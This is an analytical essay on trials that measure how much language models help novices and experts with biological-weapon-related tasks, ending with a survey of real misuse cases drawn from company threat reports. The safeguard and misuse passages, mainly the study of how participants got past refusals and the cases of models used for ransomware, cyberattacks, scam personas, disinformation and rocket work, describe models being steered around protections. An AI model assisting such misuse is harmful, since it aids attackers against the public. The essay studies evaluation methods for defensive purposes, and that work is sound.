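The largest trial in a physical laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Active Site, a research non-profit, ran it, and Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people to two groups. The 76 people in one group could use only the internet, while the 77 in the other could also use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the safety filters that normally block some biology questions.

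All participants first had a four-hour lesson on using language models. They then spent 39 four-hour sessions working alone on five laboratory tasks with low-risk materials. Three of the tasks formed the core workflow, which modelled virus production. Staff gave participants goals and safety training but no technical instructions. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which participants had used a model.

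Four of the 77 people with models completed the core workflow (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This is no evidence that models helped (P = 0.759). Only nine people succeeded, so one or two lucky participants could have changed the result, as Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out.

The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with models and 55% without (P = 0.059). After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with anything from a moderate drop in the success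 rate to more than a doubling.

The researchers had planned for a much larger effect, a rise from 18.8% to 40.4% in the share completing the core workflow. Subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted a rise from 12% to 27%. Because so few participants completed the workflow, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Even so, forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the results and one another's predictions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

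### Who the Boston novices were

Hong and colleagues advertised at universities, on social media and recruitment platforms, and at community events around Boston. Applicants had to be adults with adequate English and no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main laboratory techniques. They also had to be free for four hours every weekday for eight weeks, which effectively excluded most people with full-time daytime jobs. Students on summer break could take part more easily.

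The report describes 81% of participants as undergraduates. Half came from biological fields, 32% from other sciences or technical subjects, and 18% from the humanities or elsewhere. These figures put 82% in science and technical subjects, but a more detailed table gives 88%. The 81% matches the share who had finished high school but had no bachelor's degree, so some of these "undergraduates" may not have been students.

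They were also good at reasoning. The 127 who took a non-verbal reasoning test at the end averaged about 115, which is higher than about 84% of people score (the general average is 100, with a standard deviation of 15). In the cell-growing task, each additional standard deviation nearly doubled the odds of success (a factor of 1.91).

A more typical group might have scored one standard deviation lower. Applying that factor gives a success rate of about 39% instead of 55% with the internet alone, and 54% instead of 69% with models. Both rates fall by about 15 points, so the uplift hardly changes. A group of clever students can therefore overstate novices' ability and still give a fair estimate of how much models help them, but only if models help people with high and low scores about equally.

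### Fifty-seven people at computers

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect. Their participants worked on difficult biology questions and coding problems for up to 13 hours, entirely at computers rather than in a laboratory. Accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them. The researchers describe the novices with models as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is the odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4.

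Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The comparison was unequal because the experts worked without models and had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices generally had up to 90.

On most tests, the models alone did better than novices using them. In one molecular biology test, a model alone scored 49% and novices with models scored 25%, so a novice who copied the model's answers would have scored about twice as high.

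The 57 participants belonged to two groups. Ten, whom the researchers class as "non-STEM", answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python. Each usually did one coding task, either with or without models.

The ten made nearly 400 of about 450 attempts, judging by the number of people assigned to each question. Having each person work both with and without models removes much of the effect of individual ability from the comparison, but it doesn't make the ten any more representative of novices in general.

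"Non-STEM" is also a loose description. Most of the ten had studied subjects such as English, film or sociology, but two had studied computing and another was taking a master's in psychology with a concentration in neuroscience. A novice in biology could also be quite practised with AI. Some participants in both groups had experience evaluating language models and writing prompts. Most of those doing the written tasks were staff on hourly pay, and the researchers thank the red team at Scale AI, the data company where several of them worked.

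Among participants with models, 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty in getting past safeguards, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that current safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use. But the figure comes mainly from participants' written comments, and the suggested questions for those comments did not mention refusals. Some participants may have had no trouble because they already knew how to phrase a request. An ordinary beginner might have received more refusals, or given up after the first.

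### Ten employees at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. The pilot recruited ten of its employees with no laboratory experience for a harmless three-day task. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet.

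Three of the five participants with the model finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, four participants with the model and three without it had finished. A laboratory test confirmed the intended product for three participants with the model and two without it. Experts helped participants who got stuck, so the success rates are higher than those of people working alone.

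Employees of a weapons laboratory have passed a hiring process and may be familiar with technical procedures, even if they have never worked in a biology laboratory. Romero-Severson and colleagues write that recruiting a truly representative group is "probably impossible". They recommend recording each participant's characteristics and studying how models help different people, instead of relying on a test of statistical significance. This advice is reasonable for a pilot of ten people, but a developer deciding whether to release a model still needs some idea of how much the model helps.

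### Four definitions of a novice

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial for Amazon that set a minimum level of knowledge as well as a maximum. People in the biology part had to have passed at least one relevant college course but could not have completed a degree in the field. The researchers invited over 7,000 people, of whom more than 2,000 registered and 527 produced usable written plans across four kinds of weapon. The trial found no "material" uplift in biology. An increase counted as material only if it was statistically significant and equal to at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revisions of existing ones.

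| Trial | Definition of a novice | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | At most two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques | 153 people near Boston, mostly undergraduates |
| Zhang and colleagues | Little or no experience of complex biological experiments, by their own account | 10 people mostly from the arts and social sciences; 47 with technical backgrounds |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | No laboratory experience | 10 employees of Los Alamos |
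| Gupta and colleagues | At least one relevant college course, but no completed major or minor in the field | About 139 people in the biology part |

Different people qualify as novices under these definitions. An English graduate who had never taken a college biology course could have joined any of the first three trials but not the biology part of Amazon's. A physicist with a doctorate might have qualified as a novice in all four if she had taken a suitable biology course. Readers therefore can't infer much about a person's general scientific ability from the word "novice" in a headline.

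Gupta and colleagues exclude untrained people because they doubt that such people could act on a model's guidance. They exclude skilled people because those people may not need the guidance, and they add that including them would inflate the measured effect. This last argument seems mistaken, because a randomised trial would put skilled people in both groups and their existing ability would largely cancel out. If they could do the task without a model, including them would lower the average uplift.

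### Why the results differ

The two large studies from February 2026 appear to conflict. Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit from models, while Zhang and colleagues found a large one. The trials differed in their success measures, models, tasks and participants.

The choice of measure explains some of the gap. Hong and colleagues' main result required success at three hard tasks, so it could miss an improvement in any one of them, whereas Zhang and colleagues scored each question separately. Comparing the studies by odds is fairer, but in the cell-growing task, where models seemed to help most, the odds of success were still only about 1.8 times higher with models.

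Differences in the models probably explain little of the gap between the two studies' effects. Both studies used o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, although only 11% of Zhang and colleagues' participants used Claude Opus 4. Safeguards can't explain the gap either, because the laboratory trial switched off the safety filters and still found the smaller effect.

The main reason is most likely the type of task. When a model answers a written question, the participant only has to pass the answer on. In a laboratory, they also have to handle the equipment and notice when something looks wrong. Both of Hong and colleagues' groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Models also gave no benefit on one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, where everyone received the key scientific paper in advance, which may have removed the need for a model to find the information.

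Differences between the participants may also have contributed. Many of Zhang and colleagues' novices knew less biology than the Boston students, so they may have had more to gain, and some had more practice with AI. Nobody can tell how much this mattered, because the two groups did different tasks. Giving the Boston participants, who were already coming in for 156 hours, a few hours of the computer-based questions would have helped to separate the effect of the participants from that of the task.

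### What the subgroup comparisons could detect

Hong and colleagues checked whether models helped some participants more than others. They found no evidence that the effect depended on reasoning scores, prior biology experience or prior use of language models. However, they could examine only the cell-growing task, because too few people completed the others, and even for that task the trial could have detected only very large differences.

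The uplift in that task was 13.6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7.8 points. If the researchers had split the participants into two equal halves by their experience with AI, each half's uplift would have had a standard error of √2 × 7.8, or about 11 points. The difference between the two uplifts would have had a standard error of √2 × 11, or about 15.5 points, twice that of the overall uplift.

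By the usual standard, the two uplifts would therefore have to differ by about 30 points to be significantly different. If models raised success by 27 points in one half and had no effect in the other, the trial would probably not detect the difference. Detecting a difference between halves as large as the overall effect takes four times as many people as detecting the overall effect itself, which this trial was already too small to do.

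The published intervals are just as wide. The benefit of models, measured as an odds ratio, could more than double or fall by more than half with each standard deviation increase in reasoning score. People who reported more experience with models seemed to benefit less from them, but this could easily have been chance.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a 2026 framework for such studies, lists convenience samples among the threats to generalising from a trial. It also stresses the need for enough participants to detect differences between groups. But even a trial with 1,500 participants, if all were novices, would not show how much a model helps a laboratory technician.

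### Who was missing

People with partial training are the most obvious gap. Someone who has worked as a technician for a year was too experienced for the Boston trial but is not an expert. She can already do much of the manual work that a model can't do for her, and she may notice when its advice is wrong. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices often lack the knowledge to spot such errors. Other trials have recruited biologists with doctorates, who also differ from people with partial training.

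The laboratory trial also recruited few people for their skill with AI. Participants' use of models ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the short fragments of text that models process, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift trials and reported in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* that uneven AI literacy was a recurring problem. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that AI literacy could matter, since a skilled user should be able to do at least as well as the model alone. However, heavier use of models did not clearly predict success in the Boston trial.

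Highly motivated people are harder to imitate. The Boston participants were conscientious, attending 37 of the 39 sessions on average, but they worked for hourly pay and a bonus, and the rules forbade them to study the tasks at home. A determined attacker could work every evening for two years. Romero-Severson and colleagues consider using payment to imitate this motivation but warn that it may attract people who care mainly about the money.

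They also propose, as a rule of thumb, that the number of participants who have the model should be one divided by the chance that an attacker would give up after a failure. If that chance is 1%, the trial needs about 100 such participants. This only partly accounts for persistence, because a hundred people who each try once can't learn from earlier failures the way one person who tries a hundred times can.

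Neither laboratory trial included teams. Hong and colleagues blocked email and messaging, and Romero-Severson and colleagues kept participants apart, both to imitate someone working alone. If three people working separately each have a 6.6% chance of completing the core workflow, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.934³, or about 18%. Dividing the work according to each person's strengths would presumably raise that chance further. The trials provide no evidence on whether models help teams more or less than they help individuals.

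Nobody knows what share of potential attackers belongs to any of these groups, so there is no reliable value of U to use in the formula for coverage error. The groups also overlap. For example, three friends with some laboratory training and a good knowledge of AI would have been outside the frame for several reasons.

### What newer models change

The models in these three trials are now old. The newest model in the Boston trial, Claude Opus 4.1, came out in August 2025, when participants had only a week left. GPT-5 arrived on day 28 of 39. None of the trials covers a model as recent as GPT-6 Astra, so their small or uncertain effects cannot show that current models give novices little help.

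In the Boston trial, people with models did slightly worse on one of the core tasks, partly because the models often gave them wrong information. Newer models can do more. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 made a laboratory protocol for the same general kind of work 79 times more efficient. This is evidence of the model's ability, but it doesn't show what a beginner could achieve with it.

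Better models could make the choice of participants either less or more important. If a model can work out what a confused beginner needs, skill with AI will matter less and different groups of participants will get more similar results. But if the gains depend on connecting the model to other software, or on judging long and technical answers, skilled users will have a larger advantage. Participants are changing too, since a student who joins a trial in 2026 has probably had a year more practice with chatbots than one who joined in 2025.

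The results for the internet-only group should date more slowly. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Boston trial, wrote for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) that the trial had established a baseline for what novices can do, a question on which experts had previously disagreed. He wants similar trials about every six months, because four leading models came out while this one was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, but he says adding another model is straightforward once the participants are in place. Adding other kinds of participant is harder, and he expects teams of experts to be especially difficult to recruit. Repeating the trial with Boston students would update the results for newer models but leave out the same people each time.

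## Trained biologists in laboratory and company trials

AI companies have tested some of the kinds of people the Boston trial excluded, though at desks rather than in laboratories. In an early example, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024), OpenAI asked 50 biology experts with doctorates and 50 students to plan the creation and release of a biological weapon. Half of the participants had only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4.

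On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the experts' average scores by 0.88 points for accuracy and 0.82 for completeness. The students' scores rose by 0.25 and 0.41. *Uplift*, a later article about the trial, quotes OpenAI's verdict of "at most a mild uplift". The gains were not statistically significant, and with about 25 people in each group, the experts' larger gains could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 is also long obsolete. But giving experts and students the same tasks was a good idea, and later company trials have rarely done it.

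### Anthropic's panel of experts

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but offered it only to selected partners. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes a trial in which more than a dozen virologists, immunologists, synthetic biologists and biosecurity researchers used a version without safeguards to plan a biological catastrophe. They then graded its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The median grade was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two biology experts gave it a 3, comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4.

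Anthropic treats a median rating of 2 as a meaningful sign that a model could help people with basic technical training make known weapons. For novel weapons, it looks for a rating of 4 from at least a third of the experts, with a minimum of three. Mythos Preview therefore met the standard for known weapons but fell far short of the one for novel weapons.

These grades are opinions about uplift, because no expert did the same work without the model. The comparison they had to imagine was also difficult, since Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023. The median describes the typical expert, but a company worried about misuse should care at least as much about the experts who benefit most.

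For chemical weapons, the panel consisted of two people. Anthropic reports only that their findings were similar to the biologists'.

### Twenty-eight biologists and five runs without a human

Anthropic measured performance more directly in a separate trial. It asked biologists with PhD-level training, but no background in biological weapons or defence, to write a complete protocol for a demanding virology task within 16 hours of working time. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the procedure.

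| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Mean critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with the internet only | 6 people | 11.6 (secondary source) |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 people | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 people | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview alone, with extra tools | 5 runs | 4.0 |

Anthropic shows the internet-only average only in a chart. The 11.6 figure comes from *Claude Mythos Preview*, an unofficial wiki page, and may be slightly off, since the page also gives 6.5 for Opus 4.6 where Anthropic gives 6.6. Twenty-eight people took part. Some accounts say 33, but that includes the five runs in which the model worked alone.

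Anthropic reports that biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than those with only the internet. The comparison between models is less reliable. In an earlier trial, biologists using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, one fewer than those who later used Opus 4.6. The newer model was probably not worse. The Opus 4.5 group had four days instead of three to fit in their 16 hours, and they may have been better at the task. If such differences can change the average by one failure, they could also account for part of the 2.3-failure gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

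The runs without a human did about as well as the biologists who used the model, which suggests that the average participant's training added little to the written result. However, the extra tools may have helped the model. The best protocol by a biologist had two critical failures, compared with three in the best run without a human, so an expert may matter more for the best result than for the average one.

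Anthropic uses this trial as evidence about known weapons, where its stated concern is people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, but everyone in the trial had much more training. If PhD biologists can't write a complete protocol with the model's help, people with less training probably can't either, so the trial is informative about what such people could achieve. It is less informative about their uplift, since they would also do worse without the model.

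In a third exercise, ten PhD-level biologists used Mythos Preview to develop a catastrophic scenario. Graders found no plan that was both highly dependent on the model's help and likely to succeed, but the specialists on the expert panel consistently produced largely feasible scenarios. Anthropic concludes that the model multiplies the abilities people already have. That may be right, but the specialists might have produced feasible scenarios without the model. Anthropic assumes that experts can already find workable routes to such harms, so it gives more weight to their uplift grades than to their plans.

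### What zero top grades out of twelve can rule out

No expert gave Mythos Preview the top grade, but another dozen experts might have included someone who did. Suppose a company draws n experts at random from all the relevant experts, and a share p of that population would give the top grade. The chance that nobody on the panel gives it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that remains plausible at the usual 95% level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

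(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Experts on the panel, none giving the top grade | Share of all such experts who still might |
|---|---|
| 2 | up to 78% |
| 3 | up to 63% |
| 12 | up to 22% |
| 29 | up to 10% |
| 59 | up to 5% |
| 299 | up to 1% |

If "more than a dozen" means 12, up to 22% of experts might have given Mythos Preview the top grade of 4, which is below the one-third in Anthropic's rule. If a third of all experts would have given a 4, a random panel of 12 would have had less than a 1% chance of including none of them. The panel was therefore large enough for Anthropic's rule, as far as sampling error is concerned.

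A third may be too high a threshold. A model would still be worrying if only one expert in ten could get world-class insights out of it. A panel of 12 would miss all such experts 28% of the time (0.9¹²), and even if it included one or two, they would be too few to reach a third.

The rule works especially badly for chemistry, because both chemistry experts could have ranked the model with the best in the world without triggering the warning. The rule requires at least three top grades, so the two chemists could not trigger it if Anthropic applied it to them alone. If Anthropic pooled them with the biologists, two top grades would be far short of a third of all the grades.

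In the protocol trial, none of the 12 biologists with Mythos Preview produced a complete protocol. By the same calculation, up to 22% of similar biologists might still be able to produce one.

### Experts outside the sampling frame

All of these limits assume random selection, and Anthropic didn't draw its experts at random. It describes the panel's fields and experience but not how it recruited its members. For a trial of an earlier Claude model, Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) records that the participants came through SepalAI and Mercor, companies that supply workers to AI developers. Each group had only eight to ten people. The institute listed no comparable trial for Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI.

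A scientist may be missing because she has never dealt with an AI company, lives in the wrong country or works for a government that forbids it. If U is the share of experts outside the frame, and nothing is known about how they would grade the model, the limit for all experts becomes

upper limit = (1 − U) × 22% + U × 100%

If the frame leaves out a fifth of experts, the limit rises from 22% to about 38%, above Anthropic's one-third, and if it leaves out half, to 61%. Recruiting 1,000 experts from the same frame would cut the 22% to 0.3%, but with a fifth of experts still left out, the overall limit would be just over 20%.

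This is a worst case, since it is hard to believe that every missing expert would give the top grade. The panel's grades could be too low, because specialists in defence against biological weapons already know much of what a model could tell them, and a biologist from a neighbouring field might find it more useful. The grades could also be too high, if people who agree to test a model are unusually good at getting help from it.

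### Newer models and outside reviews

By June 2026, Anthropic considered the decision about novel weapons "a much less clear judgment" for Claude Mythos 5 than for earlier models. It thought that the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

By the time it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic had changed its definition of the threshold for novel weapons. In April, the question was whether a model could significantly help groups such as expert-backed teams. In September, it was whether a model could replace the scarce specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Testing for this requires competent participants who lack the specialists' knowledge, so a panel made up entirely of specialists is no longer enough.

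Anthropic ran a defensive exercise in which five PhD-level biologists, each paired with an expert on language models, planned how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

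Five teams are too few to establish that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, as Anthropic and the organisers believe. There are ten ways to choose two teams out of five, so even if both specialist teams had beaten all three generalist teams, that would happen by chance one time in ten. Every team also had the model, so nobody knows how far apart specialists and generalists would have been without it. Seven of nine participants thought they could not have finished the task without the model, but they hadn't tried to do it that way.

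The expert panel for Mythos 5.1 again gave a median grade of 2 in biology, and no expert has yet given any Claude model a 4. In chemistry, two experts gave Mythos 5.1 a 3 and a third gave it a 0, so the median was 3. If one of the two who gave a 3 had been replaced by someone who gave a 0, the median would have been 0.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment on the forum LessWrong, objects to this reliance on so few people ("CB" means chemical and biological). The reviewers agree that the model probably did not cross the threshold. But they suspect that fewer than ten experts were involved, point in particular to the three chemists, and want Anthropic to recruit more. They also criticise Anthropic for not having outsiders check its conclusions about chemical and biological risk, as it did for some other risks. More experts would reduce the sampling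 error. An outside assessor could also ask who declined and whom Anthropic never approached.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks after the release of Mythos 5.1, reported only modest differences between the two models on these risks. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results for Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out in November. Participants worked on two scenarios, and 27 of 32 responses described the task as impossible to finish in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. A team of specialists wrote the best report, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

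Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model is below the threshold for novel weapons, but he doubts that this kind of testing would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. He wants the company to explain what result would have changed its decision. A threshold based on a small panel's grades can also be hard to interpret, because a higher grade may reflect a better model or a more easily impressed expert. Having some of the same experts grade successive models helps. The biologists who graded both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 rated the newer model as no better or slightly worse.

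### Whether models help most where users know least

Several experts who tested Mythos Preview independently said that it was most helpful in areas the user knew little about. If they are right, panels of specialists will understate the uplift for everyone else.

One of the experts cautioned that the impression might come partly from failing to notice errors outside one's own field. A virologist can spot a bad answer about viruses but may accept an equally bad one about engineering, and then conclude that the model is better at engineering. Users' ratings of how much a model helped them can't show whether the model was better or they missed its errors, so someone who knows the subject has to judge the finished work.

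The graded results are mixed. In the crop exercise, generalists nearly matched specialists. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with models beat experts without them on three of four written tests. But when Anthropic's science fellows, who were not weapons specialists, tried to design a harmful agent with Mythos 5.1, their plans were only marginally feasible. The fellows reported that they had to use their own subject knowledge to get useful answers.

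The model's behaviour may explain the difference. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 tended to present optimistic plans and revised them readily when somebody objected. Users who knew how to challenge its advice caught more of its mistakes, while others left them in their plans. So a model may improve a beginner's plan the most and still leave an error that only an expert would notice. Such an error might lose a few marks on a written test but could ruin months of work in a laboratory.

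A model that helps beginners more than experts would not necessarily make beginners as dangerous as experts. The gap between the two groups could narrow over time, because a model that checks its own plans properly would remove much of the advantage experts get from knowing when to object to a plan.

### Whether to test experts or novices first

Researchers disagree about which group trials should prioritise. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for experts because they know what to ask and can recognise a good answer, so they should benefit from a better model before novices do. On this view, by the time a trial shows that untrained people can complete dangerous work, experts and people with partial training will have had the same help for years. The essay adds that past attackers have included trained scientists.

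A reader replied that novices could be the larger threat even if each of them is much less likely to succeed. If one person in a million wants to kill millions of people, there are 300 such people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among 200,000 biology PhDs. The essay's author accepted that novices are more numerous but answered that testing experts gives an earlier warning.

The reader's sum covers numbers and intent. It leaves out ability and uplift, and the result depends heavily on both:

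extra successful attackers = number of people × intent × ability × (uplift − 1)

Here ability is the chance of success with the internet alone, and uplift is the factor by which a model multiplies that chance. The table's figures for ability, uplift and the size of the middle group are invented. Intent is one in a million throughout.

| Group | People | Malicious people | Ability | Extra successes if a model doubles everyone's chance | Extra successes if it helps the less skilled more |
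|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 300 million | 300 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.003 | 0.057 (20 times) |
| Partly trained | 3 million | 3 | 1 in 100 | 0.030 | 0.120 (5 times) |
| Biology PhDs | 200,000 | 0.2 | 1 in 10 | 0.020 | 0.010 (1.5 times) |

PhDs add nearly seven times as much risk as novices when the model helps everyone equally, but novices add almost six times as much as PhDs when it helps beginners more. Partly trained people add the most risk in both cases. This result depends on the invented figures, but it shows that people who consider only experts and novices can overlook the group that adds the most risk.

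The assumption of equal intent is also questionable. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs a year in biological and biomedical sciences, yet attacks are extremely rare. This suggests that few experts have both the desire and the means to carry out an attack. But it doesn't establish that experts are as harmless as the reader's calculation implies, since one malicious person among 200,000 PhDs would be a rate of five per million.

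*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* attempts such a calculation more seriously, using historical cases and expert judgment. It considers a model that enables another 10% of people with bachelor's degrees in science or technical subjects to make a dangerous virus, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, or about 1.4 million per epidemic. These graduates are neither complete novices nor experts, and they are close to the group that Anthropic worries about for known weapons. If almost none of them could make the virus without the model, a trial of 29 randomly chosen graduates could rule out a rise to 10%, provided that none of them succeeded.

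According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while biomedical research organisations can apply for Mythos, the same model with looser safeguards. Professional biologists are therefore more likely than novices to have access to Mythos. Trials that remove the safeguards for everyone may overstate the uplift for novices relative to experts, unless novices can get around the safeguards.

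As models improve, though, the number of novices matters more. If one person in a million is malicious, the PhDs can never account for more than 0.2 successful attackers, however good the model is. Novices add the same number once a model raises their chance of success by one in 1,500. Ruling out a success rate that low would take a trial in which about 4,500 novices all failed, nearly 60 times the number who used models in the Boston trial. The novice-first argument may therefore be right about where the danger will eventually lie, but novice trials of a realistic size could not detect it in time.

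Detecting an effect is easier with experts than with novices, but a trial would still need roughly 200 experts in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise in their success rate from 10% to 20%. None of the company trials was close to that size. An expert trial can also give false reassurance if the model mainly supplies knowledge that experts already have. Testing partly trained people reduces both problems, because they succeed often enough for a trial to measure and still have a good deal to learn. Ideally, a trial would give all three groups the same tasks, as OpenAI did with two groups in 2024.

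### The missing laboratory trial

No published trial appears to have measured how much a language model helps experts in a physical laboratory. Hong et al. and Romero-Severson et al. tested novices. OpenAI's laboratory work with GPT-5 did not compare scientists working with and without the model. Anthropic acknowledges that a large gap remains between writing a protocol and carrying it out, and says it is supporting longer studies of laboratory skill.

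Experts are scarce and expensive, and they differ greatly from one another. The Effective Altruism Forum essay describes novices as roughly interchangeable. Novices differ more than that suggests, given how much reasoning scores mattered in Boston, but a recent graduate and a professor with twenty years in virology certainly differ more. To address the variation among experts, the essay proposes a crossover trial, in which each expert does one task with a model and a similar one without it. Half of the experts use the model for their first task, and the other half use it for their second.

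Comparing people with themselves greatly reduces the number needed. If r is the correlation between a person's scores on the two tasks, then for the same precision

people in a crossover trial ÷ people in a trial with separate groups = (1 − r) ÷ 2

If experts' scores with and without the model had a correlation of 0.6, a crossover trial with 20 experts would give as precise an estimate as a trial that divided 100 experts into two groups. But the two tasks have to be equally difficult, and an expert who learns a technique from the model in the first task can still use it in the second without the model, which would make the model look less useful than it is.

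The essay suggests measuring how much time a model saves researchers with two to five years of experience since their doctorates. Time is a sensible measure for people who would eventually succeed anyway, and it can detect smaller effects than counting successes. But recruiting only these researchers would again leave out people such as a technician with a year's experience. A crossover trial could include her with no change to its design, because her own work without the model would be the baseline.

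## People caught misusing models

A company that hires testers to imitate attackers has to decide which attackers they should imitate. The best available list of real attackers comes from AI companies, which ban accounts for misuse and publish reports on some of the people behind them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI and Google publish similar reports. The companies can often see what people asked for over weeks or months, and can sometimes work out who they were.

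### Five cases

Anthropic links the most experienced attackers in its report to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian foreign intelligence. The attackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Claude took over much of the routine work, and the operators stepped in mostly to refine its instructions. Using Claude made them faster more than it gave them new abilities.

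Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal at the other extreme, who had only basic coding skills but sold ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In its summary, Anthropic (2025) wrote that such work would once have required years of training, so this is probably the largest rise in ability of the five. The same report describes a different criminal, an extortionist whom Anthropic calls sophisticated and who targeted at least 17 organisations. The model saved this person labour. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, said in an interview quoted by OODA Loop that one person could now do what might have taken a team.

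The scam operation was an app studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude played about 4,700 invented people in conversations with at least 25,000 users. The studio paid real people to make video calls and do other things that Claude couldn't. Anthropic found roughly three AI personas for each real person. The studio already knew how to build apps and take payments, and it used Claude as a cheap substitute for staff.

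One person in Gaibandha, a district in northern Bangladesh, ran an influence campaign supporting the Awami League, the party that lost power in 2024. This person used 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 1,500 fake headlines in Bengali for rural supporters with limited literacy. Anthropic found no proof that the party was involved and no sign that the stories reached a wide audience. The model clearly increased the volume of stories, but nobody has shown that it made them more persuasive.

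The fifth case is a group in northern Yemen that was developing guided rockets and missiles. Its members already had hardware and engineering knowledge, and they used Claude in place of software engineers. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of their requests. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why.

### How far the models raised their ability

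These are Anthropic's judgments, made without the comparison group an uplift trial would have. Investigators have to infer from conversations what people could have done alone, and biographical details can mislead them. Two members of a hacking group in Changsha, China, were undergraduates, which makes them sound like the Boston novices, but one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking.

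The companies describe the overall effect differently. Anthropic's heading is "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) is more restrained, describing a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that used AI to do its existing work more efficiently and with fewer errors. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, says that attackers mostly still exploit known weaknesses, but faster and on a larger scale. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Google also warns that AI is opening such attacks to criminals with limited expertise. These accounts could all be true if AI mainly makes experienced groups faster while letting beginners carry out attacks they couldn't before.

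The largest set of cases is in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100 based on the attacker, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so differences in skill accounted for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score (0.28² ≈ 0.08).

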